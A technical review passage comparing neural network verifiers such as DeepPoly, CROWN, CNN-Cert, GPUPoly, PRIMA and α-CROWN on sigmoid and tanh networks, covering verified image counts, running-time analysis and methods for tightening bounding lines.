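DeepPoly's high percentages also depend on how the network was trained. Müller and colleagues ran DeepPoly on normally trained MNIST networks with sigmoid and tanh activations. On a sigmoid network with six layers of 100 neurons, DeepPoly verified 30 of 100 images at ε = 0.015. It had verified 80% on the adversarially trained network at twice that perturbation. On the tanh network of the same size, it verified 38 at ε = 0.006. The normally and adversarially trained networks also differ in width, so training may not explain the whole gap, but a result such as 94% depends on the network as much as on the verifier.

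### DeepPoly and CROWN on 100 MNIST images

Shi and colleagues list verified counts for DeepPoly and plain CROWN on eight of these normally trained networks. Plain CROWN is backward substitution with fixed lines, without the later additions that optimise the lines or split the problem. In the table below, "6 × 100" means six hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The convolutional networks have three layers and 3,604 neurons. The last column gives the number of images for which an attack found no adversarial example, which is an upper bound on the number any sound verifier can verify.

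| Network | ε (ℓ∞) | DeepPoly | CROWN | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 6 × 100 | 0.015 | 30 | 53 | 93 |
| Sigmoid 6 × 200 | 0.012 | 43 | 63 | 99 |
| Sigmoid 9 × 100 | 0.015 | 38 | 49 | 92 |
| Sigmoid convolutional | 0.014 | 30 | 65 | 97 |
| Tanh 6 × 100 | 0.006 | 38 | 18 | 94 |
| Tanh 6 × 200 | 0.002 | 39 | 24 | 97 |
| Tanh 9 × 100 | 0.006 | 18 | 44 | 96 |
| Tanh convolutional | 0.005 | 16 | 55 | 98 |

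CROWN verifies 11 to 35 more images than DeepPoly on each of the four sigmoid networks. On tanh, DeepPoly leads by 20 and 15 images on the two six-layer fully connected networks, while CROWN leads by 26 on the nine-layer one and by 39 on the convolutional network. These gaps are hard to reconcile with "similar precision". On both convolutional networks, plain CROWN even verifies more images than PRIMA, a more elaborate verifier that Müller and colleagues built on DeepPoly. The counts are 65 to 51 for sigmoid and 55 to 30 for tanh.

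The DeepPoly counts come from *PRIMA*, which lists the 9 × 100 networks before the 6 × 200 ones. Shi and colleagues use the opposite order, but the counts match for each network, so they copied the counts into the right columns.

CROWN's tanh counts follow an odd pattern, however. Shi and colleagues give tanh results for five other methods, including DeepPoly, and all five verify fewer images on the 9 × 100 network than on the 6 × 200 network. CROWN verifies more, 44 against 24. If these two numbers were swapped by mistake, CROWN would lead DeepPoly by 44 to 39 on the 6 × 200 network and by 24 to 18 on the 9 × 100 network, and DeepPoly would lead only on the 6 × 100 network. But a swap would not fully explain the pattern. The other five methods also verify fewer images on the 9 × 100 network than on the 6 × 100 network, whereas CROWN would still verify more, 24 against 18. The counts may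 well be correct, since the networks were trained separately and CROWN's lines behave differently from those of the other methods. Rerunning plain CROWN on the three fully connected tanh networks would settle the question.

Each count is for a single ε. Müller and colleagues chose these values so that DeepPoly would verify fewer than half of the images, which left room for their own tool to improve on it. They therefore did not choose the values with CROWN in mind, and the ranking could change at a smaller or larger ε, as it did between DeepZ and DeepPoly on convolutional ReLU networks.

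If the two counts came from separate samples of 100 images, the difference between 49 and 38 would have a standard error of about seven images, so the lead of 11 could be chance. Both tools analysed the same images, which makes the comparison more precise, but how much more depends on how many images both tools verified. The leads of 35 and 39 on the convolutional networks are too large to plausibly be chance.

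### Software as a rival explanation

Shi and colleagues attribute the differences to the bounding lines. Their table cannot establish this, because Müller and colleagues obtained the DeepPoly counts with ERAN, while Shi and colleagues ran CROWN in their own program.

ERAN's protection against rounding errors sometimes replaces DeepPoly's lines with horizontal ones, which could lower DeepPoly's counts. At a single tanh neuron with inputs between −0.3 and −0.1, DeepPoly's formulas give lines enclosing an area of 0.0009, while the horizontal lines enclose 0.038, about 44 times as much. If ERAN made this replacement at many neurons during the tests, the counts would understate how well DeepPoly's published rule performs.

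The name "CROWN" is also ambiguous here, because the 2018 paper leaves some tangent points unspecified. Shi and colleagues used a later implementation, which may choose those points in its own way. Its counts therefore measure one version of CROWN's rule.

The results give some support to the view that the lines are the main cause. A general loss of precision in ERAN would worsen DeepPoly's results on every network, yet DeepPoly leads clearly on two tanh networks. Rounding protection cannot explain this lead, because it only loosens the bounds. On those two networks, CROWN's lines must be worse than DeepPoly's, unless CROWN's program has a fault or the two programs analysed different input regions. This fits the earlier comparison, in which CROWN also did much worse relative to CNN-Cert on tanh than on sigmoid.

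Experiments on CIFAR-10 give indirect evidence about DeepPoly. Shi and colleagues trained four sigmoid and two tanh networks with adversarial training and set ε to 1/255. For each network, they discarded every image that plain CROWN could verify and every image for which an attack succeeded, then kept 100 of the rest. CROWN therefore verifies none of these images. PRIMA also verified none on any of the six networks, although the selection did not exclude images that PRIMA could verify. Since PRIMA adds constraints to DeepPoly's bounds, DeepPoly would very probably have failed on all 600 images as well.

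There is no sign on these networks of images that DeepPoly can verify but CROWN cannot. On the 6 × 100 tanh network for MNIST, by contrast, DeepPoly verified 38 images and CROWN 18, so there must be at least 20 that DeepPoly verified and CROWN did not. The CIFAR-10 test cannot detect images that only CROWN can verify, because the selection removed every image that CROWN verified. The test would also be misleading if PRIMA had failed for lack of time rather than precision.

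### How to separate the lines from the software

A controlled test would run both rules in both programs, giving four combinations for each network. This is possible because each framework can accept the other's lines. If the lines cause the difference in verified images, the counts will change with the rule but stay nearly the same across programs. If ERAN's rounding protection causes it, both rules will verify fewer images in ERAN than in CROWN's program. Running ERAN without this protection would then measure the loss directly.

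The result is meaningful only if both programs bound the difference between two scores directly and compute the hidden layers' ranges by full backward substitution. They must also treat perturbed pixels outside the valid range from 0 to 1 the same way. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, with value 0, so excluding negative values roughly halves their ranges. The experimenter must state where CROWN's tangent point lies and take CNN-Cert's rule from its source code.

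Two checks could catch mistakes before the main comparison. The first is to run all combinations on a ReLU network without ties, where they should give the same bounds apart from rounding. For the second, the experimenter rewrites a tanh network as the equivalent sigmoid network and runs the same rule on both. The certified radii should agree, and a clear difference would suggest a fault in the code for one of the two curves.

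Besides counting successful proofs, the test should record the lower bound on the margin, which shows how close each failed proof came to succeeding, and the ranges at each layer, which show where two rules begin to diverge. A further run could give both rules the same fixed ranges in the hidden layers, so that only the final substitution differs. Comparing this run with the normal one would separate the direct effect of a looser line from the effect of the wider ranges it causes in later layers.

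Finally, the test needs several values of ε and several trained copies of each network. With only one copy, an experimenter cannot tell whether DeepPoly's lead on the 6 × 100 tanh network is typical of tanh networks of that shape or specific to the weights from one training run.

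## Running time in theory and in measurement

CROWN, CNN-Cert and DeepPoly spend most of their time on the same backward substitution, so they need about the same amount of arithmetic on a fully connected network. Their measured times still differ by large factors because the programs store convolutions differently, treat rounding differently and run on different hardware.

### Counting the arithmetic

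Take a network with m layers of n neurons each. To bound all the neurons in layer k, CROWN starts with the n × n matrix W_k, which has one row per neuron. Each step back multiplies the current matrix by another n × n matrix, which takes n³ multiplications, and CROWN needs k − 1 such steps to reach the image. Upper and lower limits need separate matrices, so the total over all layers is

2n³(0 + 1 + … + (m − 1)) = m(m − 1)n³

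Replacing the activation functions with lines adds only about n² multiplications per step, where n is the number of neurons per layer. Zhang and colleagues therefore give CROWN's running time as O(m²n³) for a network with m layers, so for large networks it grows no faster than m²n³. The calculation takes about four times as long when the depth doubles and eight times as long when the width doubles.

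Singh and colleagues state DeepPoly's cost for a single neuron, as O(n²L) for L layers. One neuron has one row of coefficients, each step back takes n² multiplications, and there are at most L steps. The network has nL neurons, so the total is

nL × n²L = n³L²

This is CROWN's formula with L in place of m.

Running the network on one image takes about mn² multiplications. Bounding every neuron therefore takes as much computation as running the network about (m − 1)n times. For six layers of 2,048 neurons, that is 10,240 runs.

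CROWN's measured times roughly follow the formula. Zhang and colleagues timed tanh networks of two sizes on one processor thread. An MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 neurons took 1.6 to 1.8 seconds per image, and a CIFAR-10 network with six layers of 2,048 took 60 to 90 seconds. The formula predicts that the larger network takes 32 times as long, and the measured ratio was 34 for ℓ∞, 48 for ℓ2 and 56 for ℓ1. Some excess is expected because the formula ignores input size, which is 784 values for an MNIST image and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

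These times include the bisection search for a certified radius, which repeats the whole calculation for every ε it tries. DeepPoly's published times are for a single ε.

The slopes of the lines can also change the running time by a factor of two. Fast-Lin uses parallel lines, so its upper and lower limits can share one coefficient matrix. On large ReLU networks, CROWN with adaptive lines took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as Fast-Lin. DeepPoly's sigmoid and tanh lines are parallel when a neuron's range contains zero, but not when the range lies on one side of zero, so in general DeepPoly needs a separate matrix for each limit.

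### What convolutions save

Consider a convolutional network with m layers, an input of r × r pixels, and n filters of size k × k in each layer. If the convolutions preserve the image size, each layer has r²n neurons. Flattening the network into fully connected layers and putting r²n into CROWN's formula gives

m²(r²n)³ = r⁶m²n³

Most of this work is multiplying by zero, because a neuron in a convolutional layer depends only on a k × k window of the layer before it. That window depends on a slightly larger one in the layer before that. With 3 × 3 filters, the window is 3 pixels wide after one step back, 5 after two and 7 after three. It is never wider than mk, so a neuron has at most (mk)²n nonzero coefficients.

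Boopathy and colleagues give CNN-Cert's cost as O(r²m⁶k⁴n³). The windows account for this formula. The factor r²n appears three times in the flattened cost: once for the neurons to be bounded, once for the coefficients each has before a step, and once for those it has after. CNN-Cert still has to bound every neuron, but it can replace the other two factors with (mk)²n:

m² × r²n × (mk)²n × (mk)²n = r²m⁶k⁴n³

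Dividing the flattened cost by this cost gives a predicted speed-up of (r/(mk))⁴. The number of filters cancels, but the speed-up shrinks with depth because the windows widen with every layer until they cover most of the image, leaving few zeros to skip.

For a 28 × 28 image, 3 × 3 filters and five filters per layer, the formulas give:

| Layers | CNN-Cert | Flattened network | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
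| 4 | 3.3 × 10¹⁰ | 9.6 × 10¹¹ | 30 |
| 8 | 2.1 × 10¹² | 3.9 × 10¹² | 1.9 |

Doubling the depth multiplies CNN-Cert's computation by 64 but the computation for the flattened network by only 4. By these formulas, CNN-Cert would be slower at ten layers. Both formulas leave out constant factors, so they don't predict actual running times. They also overstate the width of the windows, which is 15 pixels after seven steps rather than 24.

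Boopathy and colleagues describe CNN-Cert's running time as similar to that of a forward pass through the network. This is a fair contrast with exact solvers, whose running time can grow exponentially, but it is not literally true. A forward pass takes about mr²k²n² multiplications, so by their own formula CNN-Cert needs m⁵k²n times as much computation, or 46,080 times as much in the four-layer example.

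A program can save more than CNN-Cert's formula suggests. The formula counts a multiplication for every pair of coefficients in two successive windows, but each coefficient actually meets only the k²n weights of a filter. Counting only those pairs gives

m² × r²n × (mk)²n × k²n = r²m⁴k⁴n³

which grows with m⁴ instead of m⁶. A general-purpose library for sparse matrices, which stores only the non-zero entries, can achieve this without any code written for convolutions.

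### CNN-Cert against dense and sparse programs

On ReLU networks, Boopathy and colleagues compared CNN-Cert with the original Fast-Lin, which uses dense matrices, and with their own sparse-matrix version of Fast-Lin. The table shows how many times faster CNN-Cert was on MNIST networks with five filters per layer, for ℓ2 perturbations. The last column gives 84/m², with 84 chosen to fit the two-layer result.

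| Layers | Formula, against dense | Measured, against dense | Measured, against sparse | 84/m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 474 | 11.7 | 20.9 | 21.0 |
| 3 | 94 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 30 | 10.5 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 12 | 8.2 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The formula correctly predicts that CNN-Cert's speed advantage over the dense version falls with depth, but it greatly overestimates the advantage for shallow networks. CNN-Cert finished in 0.06 seconds on the two-layer network, so fixed overheads probably took up much of the time.

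CNN-Cert's speed advantage over the sparse version falls almost exactly as 1/m², as expected if CNN-Cert's work grows with m⁶ and the sparse program's with m⁴. The comparison covers only seven networks and uses one fitted constant, so it supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The advantage disappears with more filters. On eight-layer MNIST networks with ten filters per layer, CNN-Cert ran at 0.9 to 1.0 times the speed of sparse Fast-Lin. On the network with 20 filters per layer, which has 58,240 hidden neurons, it ran at 0.6 times the speed and took 422 seconds per image. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 20 filters, it ran at 0.7 times the speed and took 431 seconds. The number of filters cancels in the formulas, so the further loss of relative speed must come from the constants they leave out. One possible reason is that the sparse library handles large matrices more efficiently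 than CNN-Cert's own loops.

CNN-Cert did slightly more work in this comparison because it used adaptive lines, while Fast-Lin used parallel ones. This probably made little difference to the running time. On the eight-layer network with five filters, CNN-Cert took about 18 seconds with either kind of line, so it apparently does not use equal slopes to save time.

### The tenfold lead over CROWN on sigmoid and tanh

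On that eight-layer network, Boopathy and colleagues also timed CNN-Cert and CROWN with smooth activations. These are the runs that produced the certified radii discussed earlier. The average times in seconds were:

| Activation | Distance | CNN-Cert | CROWN | CNN-Cert's speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | ℓ∞ | 18.8 | 186.7 | 9.9 |
| Sigmoid | ℓ2 | 18.8 | 180.5 | 9.6 |
| Sigmoid | ℓ1 | 19.4 | 202.3 | 10.4 |
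| Tanh | ℓ∞ | 20.3 | 188.2 | 9.3 |
| Tanh | ℓ2 | 19.7 | 219.8 | 11.2 |
| Tanh | ℓ1 | 20.0 | 182.7 | 9.1 |

CNN-Cert was about ten times as fast as CROWN, but much of this difference seems to come from the particular CROWN implementation. On the ReLU version of the network, dense Fast-Lin took 46 seconds for ℓ∞ and CROWN with adaptive lines took 208 seconds, about 4.5 times as long. CROWN's second coefficient matrix should only about double the running time, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' own tests.

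A sparse version of CROWN might narrow the gap. Sparse Fast-Lin took about 1.2 times as long as CNN-Cert on the ReLU network, or roughly 17 seconds. If sparse CROWN took twice as long as sparse Fast-Lin, it would need about 34 seconds, and CNN-Cert would be less than twice as fast on sigmoid. This is a rough estimate, because Boopathy and colleagues did not build a sparse version of CROWN.

The timings are also noisy. For the four-layer ReLU network with five filters, the same paper lists CNN-Cert's average ℓ∞ time as 2.33, 1.66 and 1.27 seconds in three tables based on ten images, and 0.98 seconds in a test with 100 images. On the eight-layer network, dense Fast-Lin took 46 seconds for ℓ∞ and 112 for ℓ1, although the choice of distance affects only the last step of the substitution. The load on the machine or the number of bisection steps may have varied. Such variation is too small to explain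 a tenfold difference, but a difference of 20% or 50% between two programs is weak evidence that one is faster.

### Drawing the lines costs little

CROWN's binary search for tangent points looks like a disadvantage next to DeepPoly's closed formula, but it is cheap compared with backward substitution.

In a network with six layers of 2,048 neurons, CROWN evaluates the curve about 1.2 million times if it halves the search interval 50 times for each of a neuron's two lines, which is enough for full double precision. Backward substitution on the same network takes about 300 billion multiplications. Even if evaluating tanh took as long as 100 multiplications, the searches would add less than 0.1% to the running time.

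Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report about 20% extra time for smooth activations. Their table shows 18% to 25% for tanh on CIFAR-10, and 28% to 40% for sigmoid and tanh on the smaller MNIST network. The count above suggests that the mathematics of the search is not the main reason for the extra time. The search code may have been slow. The bisection over ε may also have needed more steps on one network than on the other, since the ReLU and tanh networks have different weights and radii.

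The number of lines grows only with the number of neurons, while the time needed for substitution grows much faster, so drawing lines should take a smaller share of the running time as networks grow. CNN-Cert's times fit this. For ℓ2 on a four-layer network, sigmoid took 11% longer than ReLU and tanh 50% longer. On the eight-layer network, the differences were 3% and 8%. On the largest residual network that Boopathy and colleagues tested, which took about 64 seconds for ℓ∞, the differences were 1% or less.

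A user who has to choose between DeepPoly's and CROWN's lines can therefore ignore the cost of computing them, except on very small networks.

### DeepPoly's times on a processor

Singh and colleagues ran a parallel version of DeepPoly on a ten-core processor. On their sigmoid and tanh networks, each with 3,010 hidden neurons, its average time per image was at most 15 seconds, compared with up to 35 for DeepZ. The times did not change as ε increased. This makes sense for smooth activations, because every neuron whose input can vary needs two lines, however small ε is.

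CROWN took 1.6 to 1.8 seconds on an MNIST network of similar total size, much less than DeepPoly, even though CROWN used one thread and searched over ε. The networks and machines differ, so these times don't show how much faster one program is than the other. But there are good reasons to expect DeepPoly to be slower per multiplication. CROWN passes its matrix products to a standard, highly optimised library, while DeepPoly protects against rounding errors. According to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, this kind of protection doubles the memory needed, more than doubles the number of floating-point operations and rules out the standard libraries.

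DeepPoly is slower still on convolutional networks. On the ReLU network with 88,500 hidden neurons, it took 400 seconds per image, compared with 133 for DeepZ. Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to DeepZ making better use of the zeros in convolutional layers. DeepPoly was faster than DeepZ on fully connected networks, which don't have these zeros.

Singh and colleagues also point out that DeepPoly can save time by substituting all the way back for only some of the neurons, or by stopping at an intermediate layer and using the numerical ranges stored there. Both shortcuts keep the result sound but usually loosen the bounds.

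### Moving DeepPoly to a graphics processor

GPUs can carry out thousands of multiplications at once, and backward substitution suits them because the neurons in a layer can be bounded independently. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* introduced GPUPoly, which runs DeepPoly's analysis on a GPU and keeps its protection against rounding errors. GPUPoly exploits convolutions much as CNN-Cert does, by computing which window of each earlier layer a neuron depends on. It then packs that window's coefficients into a small dense matrix, which a GPU can process efficiently. The older CPU program stores each coefficient with its neuron's index, a format poorly suited to parallel arithmetic.

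GPUPoly and DeepPoly verified the same number of images, with these median times:

| ReLU network | Training | DeepPoly | GPUPoly | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 500 | normal | 8.3 s | 9.06 ms | 920 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 88,000 neurons | normal | 271 s | 266 ms | 1,020 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 × 500 | normal | 15 s | 8.04 ms | 1,870 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 48,000 neurons | for provable robustness | 12 s | 0.54 ms | 22,000 |
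| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 62,000 neurons | for provable robustness | 38 s | 0.73 ms | 52,000 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 230,000 neurons | for provable robustness | 309 s | 4.54 ms | 68,000 |

The paper's text gives a speed-up of up to 250 on normally trained networks, which does not match the times in its own table.

The very large speed-ups in the lower half come from a shortcut that works only for ReLU. Once GPUPoly computes bounds that place a ReLU neuron's range on one side of zero, it treats the neuron exactly and doesn't need to refine the range. Networks trained for provable robustness have few neurons whose ranges straddle zero, so GPUPoly can skip most of the substitution. Refinement can't be skipped this way for a sigmoid or tanh neuron, because any improvement to l or u allows tighter lines.

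The shortcut fails on adversarially trained residual networks. GPUPoly took a median of 397 seconds per image on one with 558,000 neurons, but 17 milliseconds on a network of the same design trained for provable robustness. A poster on *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* states that GPUPoly is no faster than DeepPoly on adversarially trained networks. The paper tested only ReLU networks, so there is no direct measurement for smooth activations. For those, the roughly 1,000-fold speed-ups on normally trained networks are a better guide than the larger ones, though they may also come partly from the shortcut.

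### Memory as the limit

On a GPU, memory can be a tighter limit than running time. Full CROWN was a candidate for comparison in the same paper, but the available GPU implementation ran out of memory on most of the test networks on a 16 GB GPU.

A layer with 32 filters on a 32 × 32 image has 32,768 neurons, so a full matrix of coefficients between two such layers has more than a billion entries and takes 4.3 GB in single precision. The upper and lower limits need one matrix each, and the program holds both the old and the new coefficients during a step, which brings the total to about 17 GB. With 3 × 3 filters, a neuron's window five steps back contains only 11 × 11 × 32 = 3,872 coefficients, about an eighth of a full row. If the matrix is still too large, GPUPoly processes its rows in batches.

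The paper therefore compared GPUPoly with CROWN-IBP, a faster but usually less precise variant of CROWN. On the normally trained MNIST network with six layers of 500 neurons, CROWN-IBP took 0.13 milliseconds per image, and GPUPoly took about 70 times as long. But CROWN-IBP verified none of the 9,844 images, while GPUPoly verified 7,291.

### Current software and CNN-Cert's advantage

Most current work that uses CROWN's method runs it through auto_LiRPA, an open-source library for GPUs. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and Zhang, 2020) extended CROWN from layered networks to any computational graph, so users don't have to derive new formulas for each architecture. *Documentation for auto_LiRPA* lists "CROWN/DeepPoly" as a single backward method. The library is also the core of α,β-CROWN, a later verifier that adds optimised lines and branch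 and bound.

*auto_LiRPA* added a memory-efficient GPU implementation of CROWN's backward bounds for convolutional layers in October 2020, according to its changelog. The GPUPoly experiments may have used an earlier version, so the memory failures in those experiments would not necessarily occur with the library today.

*Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares its GPU verifier, Scepter, with ERAN and auto_LiRPA. On average, Scepter ran the DeepPoly analysis 87 times as fast as ERAN and twice as fast as auto_LiRPA. If the averages cover similar networks, auto_LiRPA was about 40 times as fast as ERAN. auto_LiRPA used 1.4 times as much GPU memory as Scepter.

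Part of the remaining running time is GPU idle time, which formulas such as O(m²n³) do not include. Scepter cut this idle time by a factor of 14 relative to auto_LiRPA, partly by reducing communication with the CPU.

GPUPoly is also still used as a base for new tools. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025) adapts it to attacks that change only a few pixels. It changes how GPUPoly computes bounds over the input region and keeps the existing optimisations in the rest of the program.

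CNN-Cert is unlikely to be faster than these programs. Its speed advantage was largest over software that flattened convolutions into dense matrices, and a sparse-matrix library on the same processor eliminated that advantage on the larger networks. GPUPoly uses the same windows as CNN-Cert but processes them in parallel on a GPU, while CNN-Cert's published implementation runs on an ordinary processor. The GPUPoly experiments did not include CNN-Cert, so the size of the gap is unknown. A fair comparison on sigmoid and tanh networks would run CNN-Cert's window method and auto_LiRPA on the same GPU, with the same lines and one fixed ε.

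## What later verifiers add on sigmoid and tanh networks

In 2021, DeepPoly still counted as the state of the art on sigmoid and tanh networks. Müller and colleagues reported that their verifier, PRIMA, proved robustness for up to 30% more images than existing work on sigmoid networks and up to 34% more on tanh networks. These figures are PRIMA's largest leads over DeepPoly on the eight MNIST networks discussed earlier. PRIMA verified 73 images to DeepPoly's 43 on the 6 × 200 sigmoid network, and 52 to 18 on the 9 × 100 tanh network. Each test used 100 images, so the reported gains are percentage points, and on the tanh network PRIMA verified almost three times as many images as DeepPoly.

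The label was already doubtful for sigmoid networks. VeriNet dates from 2020, though Shi and colleagues may have run a later version. In their tests on the three fully connected sigmoid networks, it verified 65, 81 and 56 images, 18 to 38 more per network than DeepPoly. On the three fully connected tanh networks, it verified slightly fewer than DeepPoly.

Later methods outperform DeepPoly and CROWN on all eight networks. In the table below, "tuned lines" means α,β-CROWN without branch and bound, and "GenBaB" means the full method with branch and bound.

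| Network | Better of DeepPoly and CROWN | PRIMA | Tuned lines | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 6 × 100 | 53 | 53 | 62 | 71 |
| Sigmoid 6 × 200 | 63 | 73 | 81 | 83 |
| Sigmoid 9 × 100 | 49 | 56 | 62 | 62 |
| Sigmoid convolutional | 65 | 51 | 84 | 92 |
| Tanh 6 × 100 | 38 | 61 | 65 | 65 |
| Tanh 6 × 200 | 39 | 68 | 72 | 78 |
| Tanh 9 × 100 | 44 | 52 | 58 | 59 |
| Tanh convolutional | 55 | 30 | 69 | 75 |
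| Total | 406 | 444 | 553 | 585 |

Attacks found no adversarial example for 766 of the 800 images. DeepPoly verified 252 of those 766, plain CROWN 371 and GenBaB 585. Most of GenBaB's lead over plain CROWN comes from tuning the lines, which adds 182 images, and branch and bound adds another 32.

### Tuning the lines for the output

CROWN and DeepPoly choose each neuron's lines from l and u alone. α-CROWN, published in 2021, starts from such lines and then adjusts them by gradient descent to tighten the bound on the network's output. For sigmoid and tanh, it does this by moving the tangent points.

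The earlier example of a tanh neuron with a range from −1 to 2 shows how this works. The task is to find an upper limit on h − 0.5y, where y is the neuron's input and h its output. If the upper line is the tangent at d and its slope is at least 0.5, the limit occurs at y = 2 and equals

B(d) = tanh(d) + tanh′(d)(2 − d) − 1

The derivative of this limit with respect to the tangent point is

B′(d) = −2 tanh(d) tanh′(d)(2 − d)

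CROWN's rule puts the tangent point at 0.458, which gives a limit of 0.69. The derivative of the limit with respect to the tangent point is −1.08 there, so moving the point right lowers the limit. With a step size of 0.2, the first step moves the point to 0.674 and lowers the limit to 0.46. The second moves it to 0.878 and lowers the limit to 0.27, which matches the true maximum to two decimal places.

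In a full network, α-CROWN adjusts the tangent points of all neurons together. Each step repeats the backward substitution with the new lines, then computes how the output bound changes with each tangent point. The lines remain valid throughout, so stopping the search at any step still gives a sound bound. But with several hidden layers, the search may end with poor tangent points.

Tuning takes far longer than a single backward substitution. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, timed α-CROWN on two MNIST networks with six layers of 500 neurons, using 100 images, an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 and four processor cores. "SLiR" in the table is their method.

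| Method | Sigmoid: images verified | Sigmoid: total time | Tanh: images verified | Tanh: total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN before tuning | 27 | 16 s | 10 | 19 s |
| α-CROWN after tuning | 33 | 3,185 s | 20 | 3,579 s |
| SLiR before tuning | 29 | 205 s | 16 | 201 s |
| SLiR after tuning | 33 | 4,966 s | 21 | 4,953 s |

With tuning, α-CROWN took about 195 times as long and verified six more images on the sigmoid network and ten more on the tanh network. It needed roughly half a minute per image, which is still practical on an ordinary processor. A user who needs a quick answer can try the untuned lines first and tune them only if the proof fails.

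### Choosing the slope first

SLiR, short for "shifting-based linear relaxations", tunes the slope of each line instead of its tangent point. For an upper line with slope m, it computes the smallest intercept that keeps the line above the curve:

b(m) = max (tanh(y) − m·y), for l ≤ y ≤ u

For tanh, this maximum can occur only at l, at u, or where the curve has slope m, which is at y = ±artanh(√(1 − m)). The same four points are enough for checking a line. On the range from −1 to 2 with m = 0.5, the values at these points, from left to right, are −0.262, −0.266, 0.266 and −0.036. The intercept is therefore 0.266, and the line is the tangent at 0.881.

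Every slope gives a valid line, but some slopes are never worth using. On this range, an upper line with slope 0.9 meets CROWN's upper line at y = −1 and lies above it everywhere else. Kern and colleagues prove that the search for an upper line needs only the slopes of the smallest concave function above the curve. Here, those run from the slope of DeepPoly's upper line to that of CROWN's. For the lower line, the useful slopes run from 0.420 to 0.582. CROWN's lower line has slope 0.582, while DeepPoly's has slope 0.071, which is outside that interval.

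Before tuning, SLiR's main advantage is on tanh, where it verifies 16 images and α-CROWN verifies 10. Kern and colleagues show one tanh neuron where α-CROWN's initial lines enclose an area of 7.48 and SLiR's enclose 4.54. This fits the earlier finding that CROWN's lines can be very loose when one end of the range is much further from zero than the other. After tuning, the two methods differ by only one image on tanh and verify the same number on sigmoid, and SLiR takes 1.4 to 1.6 times as long as α-CROWN.

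The paper's headline result, up to 7.8 times as many verified properties, matches a network with the activation y·tanh(y), not a sigmoid or tanh network. SLiR verified 86 images on that network, and the best earlier tool verified 11. SLiR is mainly useful for activations like this one, because a programmer only has to supply the points where the curve has a given slope, or a limit on how steep it gets.

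### Searching for tangent points without gradients

König, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks*, reduced the search to two numbers for the whole network, a starting point s and a multiplier ψ. For each neuron, the search starts with the tangent at s. If that tangent crosses the curve, the search moves to sψ, then sψ², and so on until the tangent is valid. Neurons with different ranges therefore get different tangent points from the same s and ψ. For tangents on the negative side, the search uses negative starting points.

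An optimisation program called SMAC chooses s and ψ. It builds a statistical model of how they affect the output bound, uses it to pick the next pair to try, and updates the model with the result. SMAC tries 150 pairs for each image, and each try requires computing the network's bounds again.

König and colleagues tested this on 16 combinations of network and perturbation size, with 100 images each. They report that the average lower bound on the margin improved by 25% on average. Much of this comes from one combination, with a convolutional sigmoid network for CIFAR-10, where the bound rose from −15.6 to −5.5. They count this as a 184% improvement because they divide the change by the new value. Dividing by the old value would give 65%. The average improvement over the other 15 combinations is 14%.

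The number of verified images rose only from 252 to 260 over all 16 combinations. Neither a bound of −15.6 nor one of −5.5 proves robustness, so a large improvement in a very loose bound may produce no new proofs.

On sigmoid, the baseline was CROWN with gradient tuning, and the gain over it was small. However, a search over only two numbers found better lines in most of the sigmoid tests, so the gradient search had not found the best ones. On tanh, the version of CROWN in these experiments had no tuning, and the new method verified one more image across four perturbation sizes.

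### Constraints that tie neurons together

Verifiers that tune the lines still treat each neuron separately, so they face the same limit on precision as the original tools. In the earlier example of two tanh neurons whose outputs always sum to zero, even the tightest possible boundaries around each curve give an upper bound of 0.40 on the sum, because they allow both outputs to be too high at once. A joint constraint that the sum of the two outputs is at most zero would remove this error.

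PRIMA looks for constraints of this kind in four steps:

1. It divides each layer into overlapping groups, typically of three to five neurons.
2. For each group, it bounds the inputs and their sums and differences. With three neurons, this gives 26 constraints.
3. It cuts the resulting region into pieces on which it can bound the activation functions tightly, then encloses all the pieces in one convex shape.
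4. It passes the constraints that describe this shape to a linear programming solver, which computes the bound on the output.

Finding the smallest convex shape exactly takes too long for larger groups, so Müller and colleagues developed a polynomial-time approximation for PRIMA. PRIMA still requires much more computation than DeepPoly because it starts with the bounds from a fast verifier such as DeepPoly, then builds the joint constraints and solves the linear programs.

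PRIMA's extra work lets it verify more images than DeepPoly. On the 6 × 100 tanh network, for example, PRIMA verifies 61 images and DeepPoly 38. But tuned lines verify more images than PRIMA on all eight networks, even though PRIMA, unlike tuned lines, can pass the single-neuron ceiling. This is probably because PRIMA starts from DeepPoly's ranges. If those ranges are very wide, the joint constraints have to cover a large region and lose much of their advantage. Adding PRIMA's constraints to tuned lines would test this explanation.

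In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) reduce the computation by building joint constraints for only two or three neurons at a time, all from one layer. They add and subtract the neurons' outputs in every combination that involves at least two of them, which gives four sign patterns for two neurons and 20 for three. They then tighten each constraint by gradient methods and by splitting the neurons' ranges. All other neurons keep their ordinary lines.

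They built this into Marabou, a verifier that normally uses DeepPoly for its bounds and splits the problem when the bounds are too loose. Their only test with an S-shaped activation used a network that mixes sigmoid with a variant of ReLU. The test consisted of 36 questions about a single MNIST image, with perturbations from 0.02 to 0.08.

| Initial bounds in Marabou | Questions solved | Average time per solved question |
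|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 18 | 19 s |
| DeepPoly with a few joint constraints | 27 | 22 s |
| DeepPoly with joint constraints for nearly all neurons | 18 | 50 s |

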